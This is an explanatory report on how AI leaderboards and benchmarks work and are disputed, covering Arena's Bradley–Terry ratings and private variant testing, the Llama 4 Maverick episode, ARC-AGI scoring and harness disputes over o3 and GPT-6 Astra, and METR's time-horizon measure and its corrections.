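Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public votes on their answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. They turned it into a company called LMArena in April 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. Unlike OpenAI, which built models that competed on SWE-bench, Arena doesn't build a model that competes in its ranking. But its customers include the companies whose models it ranks, and it sets the rules for how they can test those models before launch.

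A visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns which model wrote each answer. Arena calls each contest a battle. Because visitors write the requests, Arena has no fixed list of answers for a developer to leak or memorise.

### How votes become ratings

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ. The probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is:

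P = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to ratings on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength. If R is a model's rating, the formula becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Suppose one model is rated 1,300 and another 1,200. The exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so the stronger model should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their battles (ignoring ties). With a gap of 10 points it would win only 51.4%, and few users would notice the difference.

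Each rating has a confidence interval because it depends on a limited number of votes. An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, gives OpenAI's o3 a rating of 1,079 (interval 1,073 to 1,086) and a version of ChatGPT-4o a rating of 1,078 (interval 1,071 to 1,085). The intervals overlap, and those votes can't establish which model is stronger.

### What voters prefer

An Arena rating measures which answers Arena's voters prefer. Companies and reporters often use it to say which model is best. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) calls the site the de facto scorecard for leading models and says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings in launch announcements.

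Arena's voters may not want the same things as other chatbot users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, notes that its users lean towards software developers and that it limits prompt length. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on the leaderboard. But according to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, it was the most heavily used model that month on OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models. Usage is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on price and one large customer can shift the ranking. Still, people choosing a model for real work evidently had different priorities from Arena's voters.

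Surge AI criticizes Arena more harshly, saying that voters reward answers that look impressive even when they are wrong. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human ratings of AI answers and competes with Arena for customers, so it has an interest in this result. The figure is also surprisingly high, because random votes would differ from Surge's judgments about half the time. If the votes were that random, all models would have about the same rating. Their ratings differ, so voters are clearly responding to something, though it may not be accuracy.

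Arena offers a partial remedy called style control, which estimates what voters would prefer if formatting and style made no difference. This can reduce the advantage of a long answer full of bullet points, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared in second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The ranked model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental," a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human judges. The version people could download was different. In Surge's example, the customised model answered a question about the time with a bulleted list, bold text and emojis.

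In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers." Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable model to the site and promised to update its policy. The Decoder reported that the downloadable model performed "significantly worse."

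Arena could quickly correct its own ranking, as Hugging Face could with its MMLU scores, but it couldn't make Meta withdraw its launch claims. Readers who saw only the announcement might never have learned about the second result.

### Private tests and unequal data

The audit by Singh and colleagues appeared later that month. Cohere, a Canadian company that also builds language models, led the work with researchers from several universities. Cohere had noticed that one of its models appeared in fewer battles than competitors' models. When it asked the organisers about this in November 2024, it learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model before choosing one to release.

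The audit used records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. The Decoder reports seven from Amazon. Reka, a smaller company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Counting models that handle images would add 16 for Meta.

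These are estimates, because a model can misidentify its maker. The researchers were also watching as Meta prepared a major launch, which probably makes Meta look unusual compared with companies that tested more at other times. Even so, testing many variants was clearly an established practice. Arena announced on 27 April that its users had taken part in more than 300 pre-release tests.

Private tests also gave companies more data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt visitors send it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's service could request only 20% of the data involving its model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34%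 of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka.

Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
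|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Against the same opponent, that increase would be a gain of about 200 points on Arena's rating scale. However, GPT-4o judged these answers, and human voters might not have given the model such a large gain.

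Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ratings because the prompts change over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at other languages would have been tested on fewer of the prompts it handled well. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. The simulation doesn't measure how often this happened on Arena.

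### The luck in choosing the best variant

A company that tests many variants and releases the highest scorer will tend to pick one that was lucky. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and each measured rating has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true rating, so the winner will look about 15 points better than it is.

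An error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard deviation after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. That gives 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The average effect of choosing the best is:

| Equal variants tested | Overstatement after 1,200 votes each | Overstatement after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
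| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

The Leaderboard Illusion gives much larger figures from simulations, but they conflict. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 from testing 20. The first figure implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27, so they can't come from the same simulation. The Decoder mistakenly reported the 100 points as an experimental result.

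Singh and colleagues ran two small experiments on the real site. They first submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The confidence intervals extended about 20 points each way, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point gap probably includes a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions, although the intervals still overlapped.

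### What Arena disputed

Arena published a point-by-point reply, and some of its objections concerned facts. It said open models had 40.9% of the battles, rather than 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because of definitions. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights, or 38.6% together.

Arena was right that the simulated 100 points depended on a spread the researchers had chosen, and that the training experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. The effect of luck is therefore small compared with the 100 points in the headlines, but large enough to reorder close competitors.

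The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was an undisclosed privilege. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the claim that Arena favoured all large companies over Cohere. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear and that small laboratories may not have known they could do so.

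In its other objections, Arena accepted the facts but disputed their meaning. It said the difference between the two ratings for the identical model was within the expected error. Singh and colleagues could agree, since their concern was that a company could keep whichever rating was higher by chance. Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said this gave visitors a better experience.

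The deepest disagreement was over whether developers should tune their models to please Arena's voters. Arena told critics that helping models suit millions of people's preferences was "a positive thing," according to The Decoder. This is reasonable for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot, but less helpful to someone who uses the ranking to find the most accurate model or the best one for a long programming job.

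Willison found Arena's reply disappointing for another reason. Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released, but the concern was that companies could choose which model to release after seeing the scores. He asked for a note beside each top model saying how many variants its developer had tested and what their results were.

### The present rules

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers the Llama 4 problem. A company can have a score listed before its model is generally available if visitors can already chat with the model on Arena. The company must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

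If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has retested the model. It does the same if the company misses the two-week deadline or withdraws access within 30 days. Meta's experimental Maverick would have failed these conditions. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference, which could be difficult when a model is available only through its developer's online service.

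A third rule deals with lucky test results. When a company releases a model that it has tested anonymously, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until it has collected enough fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates the label to 18 September 2025. In its April reply, Arena had planned to require 2,000 fresh votes only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule is stricter because it covers every anonymously tested model, but it has no stated minimum number of fresh votes.

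Fresh votes correct well for luck because they played no part in choosing the variant, so a rating based only on them has no selection effect. If Arena also keeps the old votes, the effect shrinks as new votes arrive. A 15-point overstatement from 1,200 votes would fall to about 8 points after another 1,200, and to 1.5 after another 10,800.

Fresh votes don't remove the gain from tuning a model to voters. Suppose voters like some of the ten variants more than others, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 10. The highest scorer will on average appear 34.4 points better than a typical variant. About 6.9 of those points are luck and will disappear with fresh votes. The other 27.5 will remain, because new voters like the same things as the old ones. In the Arena-Rank example, Meta's tuned Maverick still has a rating of 1,067, high enough to win about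 48% of its battles against o3.

Arena continues to let companies test several variants privately, "subject to our system's constraints." It gives them the results in private and shares conversation data to help them improve their models. A company can withdraw an unreleased variant during testing, whereas it can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Of the five reforms that Singh and colleagues proposed, Arena has clearly adopted only the last:

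| Proposed reform | Arena's present rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested variant | Results of private tests go only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at once | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | Arena can retire models, with no quotas |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
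| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from battles |

Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles involving models that appear often, to stop frequent exposure from distorting the ratings. This helps the ranking but doesn't reduce the extra data those models' developers receive. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

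### Who pays Arena

When the Berkeley team announced the company in April 2025, LMArena promised that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider." Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that LMArena hadn't settled on a business model, but that charging developers for evaluations was already an option. In May LMArena raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office.

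The paid service, AI Evaluations, followed in September 2025. LMArena sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis of how people respond to their models, and promises results on an agreed schedule. It also promised to evaluate all publicly released models the same way "regardless of any commercial interest." The service's annualized revenue was $30 million by December and had passed $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the valuation at $3.1 billion in October.

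Arena charges customers by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, according to Sacra, a market research firm. More private testing can therefore bring in more money, which gives Arena a financial reason to reject a limit on it. Arena also has a reason to protect its reputation, because a rating that nobody trusts would be worth little to customers.

The evidence doesn't show that becoming a company caused Arena to allow private testing. Meta tested its 27 variants in March 2025, before the company existed and six months before Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, began. Arena defended the practice in April, also before it had that service to sell. The timing of the later rules doesn't suggest a retreat either, since Arena introduced the preliminary label two days after launching AI Evaluations.

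Some of Arena's later decisions probably made the ratings more accurate. It removed repeated prompts, which discarded about 10% of votes, and filtered out people who seemed to vote arbitrarily. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, and it corrected for both. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards, though it gave no reason in the changelog.

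A change in September 2026 is harder to interpret. In June, Arena had launched a separate leaderboard for agents that uses signs such as retries and complaints as well as votes. One of its scores measured how well a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena changed the score to reward models that needed fewer corrections, and said the old version had missed an advantage of the newest leading models. The new method makes sense, because the old one gave models that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit. It also benefits companies that are likely to buy Arena's services, and Arena addressed its explanation to "the community and our customers."

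A more direct test would compare how many private variants paying and non-paying developers had tested, and how far their scores moved once new votes arrived. Outsiders can't do this with the public data, because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes and doesn't publish the results of private tests. Singh and colleagues can't do it either, because their data end five months before the paid service began. Arena could publish the number of variants behind each score, as Willison asked, without revealing anything about how the models work.

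## ARC-AGI and the foundation that certifies its scores

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first in 2019. A nonprofit foundation that he co-founded now runs companies' models on secret puzzles and publishes the results. Like Arena, the foundation takes money from companies whose models it tests, but as donations rather than fees.

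A puzzle in the original format shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. In an invented example, one pair starts with a single red square on black and ends with that square's whole row in red. Another pair does the same with a blue square. The test-taker then gets a grid with one green square and has to produce a grid with that row in green, with every square correct.

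Chollet explained the design in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. The puzzles therefore require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. By this definition, a score means less if the system has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, but a percentage of correct answers doesn't show how much it practised.

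The 2019 paper called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. By 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the name had become ARC-AGI, with AGI standing for artificial general intelligence. Data Phoenix describes it as an evaluation to track progress towards AGI, which is a natural reading of the name. Chollet rejects a pass as proof of AGI, but the foundation makes that conclusion tempting by calling its work a "North Star" towards AGI.

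### Secret puzzles and verified scores

The foundation divides its tasks into three sets:

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | The foundation, and companies' systems during a test | Verified scores for leading models |
| Private | A few trusted parties | The prize competition |

To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the puzzles in its semi-private set to an outside company's computers. It requires the company to agree not to keep them, but accepts that some may leak over time.

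Hidden puzzles can expose a system that was tuned to the public ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won a 2020 competition scored 39% on public puzzles and 17% on semi-private ones, while researcher Ryan Greenblatt's system scored 42% and 43%. The foundation now expects an outside submission's two scores on the first ARC-AGI test to be within 10 points of each other. On the third test it allows 15 points, so a system that scores below 15% on both sets can't fail this check.

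Since November 2025, ARC Prize has recognised a score as verified only if it comes from the foundation's official process on hidden tasks. (MLPerf, by contrast, reviews results that companies produce themselves.) The main rules are:

1. The foundation chooses which models to test. A commercial service needs revenue of more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers is less likely to build a model that is good only at the benchmark.
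2. The foundation runs the model once, normally without web search or other tools.
3. It publishes the cost at retail prices beside the score, and no run may cost more than $10,000.
4. The developer can display a badge next to the verified score. If a developer manipulates a result, the foundation can remove it and ban the developer from future tests.

Other developers can use a community leaderboard. Its scores are self-reported unless noted otherwise, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Three outside academics review the policy but not every result.

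Running each test once saves money but makes the score depend heavily on chance. With 100 puzzles, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The foundation publishes an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's release, so a company could keep a poor result private by never releasing that version, much as companies could at Arena. The foundation does tell companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

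### The o3 announcement

In December 2024, the foundation joined Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a company event to present results for an unreleased model called o3. The previous GPT-4o had reached 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 semi-private puzzles at two computing budgets:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
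| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |

The larger run scored 12 points higher than the smaller one but used about 172 times as much computing. A person would have solved a puzzle for roughly $5. Only the smaller run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and the foundation required future results to include their cost.

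These costs are estimates, because o3 had no price yet. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original figure for running 400 public puzzles on the smaller budget as $6,677. In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and the figure rose tenfold to $66,772. Knoop, quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, called the new price a better proxy, but still a proxy. At that price, the smaller semi-private run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit. In December 2025 the foundation switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which brought the run back under the limit. The foundation seems to have missed one row of its table, which still lists $66,772 for the public puzzles, although their 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at the new price.

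OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The foundation publishes those puzzles for research and development and tested o3 on others, so this wasn't cheating. But the foundation hadn't tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. The foundation later described the training less carefully, as covering 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset," which could suggest that o3 had seen most of the test.

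Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough, but wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI," and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He suggested that we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Data Phoenix reported that o3 had beaten the 85% baseline "set by humans," but the human baseline depends on who is tested. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition.

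OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one it had announced. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. A heading in The Decoder's report read "OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than o3-preview." The heading may be a joke, but it treats the score as an amount of AGI.

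The lower scores are compatible with December's results. OpenAI hadn't trained the released model directly on the puzzles, had given it less computing power and had tuned it for use in products. The label "low" also changed meaning, from a budget of six samples per puzzle in December to the model's shortest reasoning setting in April.

At the high setting, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The foundation kept this result off the leaderboard because the model tended to finish easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%. A developer scoring itself might have been tempted to report the 82%.

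### From grids to games

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but more complicated rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the tasks therefore doesn't mean a typical person could solve them all. The released version of o3 scored below 3%, and the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%.

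Competitors soon beat this test too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% prize threshold in results published on 4 December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so solving a game by long trial and error earns less credit. This score is closer to Chollet's idea of efficient learning than a percentage of correct answers is, although it still doesn't count practice during training.

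ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% in May. Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under one of the foundation's test conditions and 62.7% under another.

### OpenAI's score and the verified one

The two test conditions followed a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a verified score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the foundation's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game's history when it grew too long. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it.

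| Who ran GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| OpenAI | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |

The settings made a large difference, but only the last two rows show how large. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, a verified score on semi-private games. Sol's verified score would have reached only about 22% if OpenAI's settings had raised it by the same ratio. This estimate is rough because the ratio could differ between sets of games.

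Chollet replied that developers couldn't use a harness built for the benchmark but could use general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies used different settings, but accepted it if they clearly reported the settings and cost.

The foundation then tested Astra both ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

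| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The foundation doesn't explain why, but without hidden reasoning Astra may have put more of its reasoning into the notes, which carried over to the next move.

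All the Astra runs also exceeded the foundation's written spending limit, which was still $10,000 in late November. They cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out the mistake and admitted that The Next Web had made it too. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

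The foundation had published both of Astra's scores on launch day, with labels. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table, puts 7.78% and 99.95% in the same column without naming the harness, which makes the same mistake easy to repeat. In the latest scores, the harness even changes which company leads:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, summary table | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
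| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The last column comes from Faisal. As with coding agents, the right harness depends on the claim being tested. For comparing models with people, the case for using the adapter is stronger than the foundation acknowledges, because the foundation aims to test both by the same procedure, and a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking on the previous move.

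### What the name means after each replacement

The foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so its tests have to change as AI improves. By Chollet's 2024 criterion, finding another task that is easy for people and hard for AI is evidence that a gap remains. New tasks also reduce the damage from leaks. With the version numbers, readers can see that 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 are scores on different tests.

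The ARC-AGI tests now measure different abilities under one name. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 test whether a system can infer a rule from examples, while ARC-AGI-3 also tests exploration and planning. A company that passes one version can fairly complain that the goal has changed, especially if the foundation had presented that version as a guide to AGI.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) challenged claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the model was AGI. He called its ARC-AGI result impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI," and expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world work. The foundation largely agrees. It said of the model that it was "not claiming that it is AGI," and noted that the foundation's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of real life.

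The foundation has also acknowledged that it wrongly predicted AI would need more actions than people, even in games the AI could solve. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among players who completed each level, so it leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

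ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may change the meaning of the name more than the earlier replacements did. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas. If ordinary people also find those tasks hard, a low score won't show the gap Chollet described in 2024 between what is easy for people and what AI can do.

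## METR's time horizon and its authors' corrections

A score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 means little to someone who has never seen the games. In March 2025 METR, the nonprofit that later asked software maintainers to review SWE-bench patches, proposed a measure that needs less explanation, based on how long the same work takes a person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Many readers misinterpreted the two hours, and METR has published several corrections to their interpretations and to its own numbers.

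### From task times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest were single steps of a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. The longest took people many hours. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. The calculation has four steps:

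1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.)
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
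4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the length of a task, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, P is 50% whatever the value of β. For any other success rate p, a technical note from METR (2026) gives the task length as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80% this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon depends on β as well as h. Here are two invented models, both with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes:

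| Task length | Success of model A (β = 1) | Success of model B (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 120 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 480 minutes | 20% | 33% |

Model A's 80% horizon is 30 minutes and model B's is 7.5. A is the better choice for someone who needs reliable help with short jobs, although B does better on the eight-hour tasks. The table also illustrates a weakness in the method. β sets the shape of the whole curve, so extra successes on very long tasks can flatten it and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

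Among the real models in the paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5, released later, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

In the paper's main result, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3's was about 110 minutes.

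### What the hours don't mean

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its running estimates, the organisation answers common misunderstandings. In January 2026 METR (2026) also published a longer list of limitations by Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors. Between them they reject most of the obvious readings of a two-hour horizon:

| Mistaken reading | Correction |
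|---|---|
| The model can work unattended for two hours | The hours are a person's. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster |
| People can hand it any task shorter than two hours | It will still fail at many of them, and some work needs a success rate above 98% |
| It can do any intellectual task that takes two hours | The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter |
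| It can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day | The comparison is with a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project |
| A four-hour horizon would automate twice as much of a job | The model would fail in more complicated ways, and each failure could take more human labour to fix |

The 50% is an average over tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives the model the same kind of job every day may therefore see it succeed nearly always or almost never.

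Using contractors' times to measure task length makes a large difference. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An issue that a maintainer fixes in ten minutes could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 50 minutes to three hours, depending on the contractor. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

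The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because a program has to score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task, and models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks most resemble real work. That is a good argument against taking the hours at face value, but it is less damaging to the trend, because performance on the messier half had improved at a similar pace.

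### Early readings of the chart

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts applied a result about software to tasks in general, a generalization the paper didn't make. METR's first announcement may have encouraged this, since its title referred only to "long tasks." The paper's title now includes "Long Software Tasks."

Specialists sometimes simplified the measure too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the estimates, describes a model's result as the longest task it can complete. By that definition, o3 would have scored more than four hours, because it completed several tasks of that length, but its 50% horizon was under two hours.

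Forecasters had a better reason to use the chart, because Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from it themselves, projecting that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued. Others have used the chart to forecast much more. Kwa warned that in one well-known forecasting model, from the AI Futures Project, changing a single assumption about how fast growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. METR's data provide little evidence about which value is right.

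The chart has also reached policymakers. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments. Officials who see the chart in that report may never read METR's list of corrections, though citing the chart isn't itself a misreading.

### Corrections to METR's own numbers

METR publishes a confidence interval with each estimate. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was high because the test had too few long tasks to rule out a horizon of that length. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

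The trend is more certain than any one estimate because some errors affect every estimate. If METR chose tasks that were unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would rise, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would change much less.

METR's staff made similar points to reporters. In February 2026 Sydney Von Arx told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph" in many ways. The journalist Derek Thompson later quoted the remark in an article on myths about the chart.

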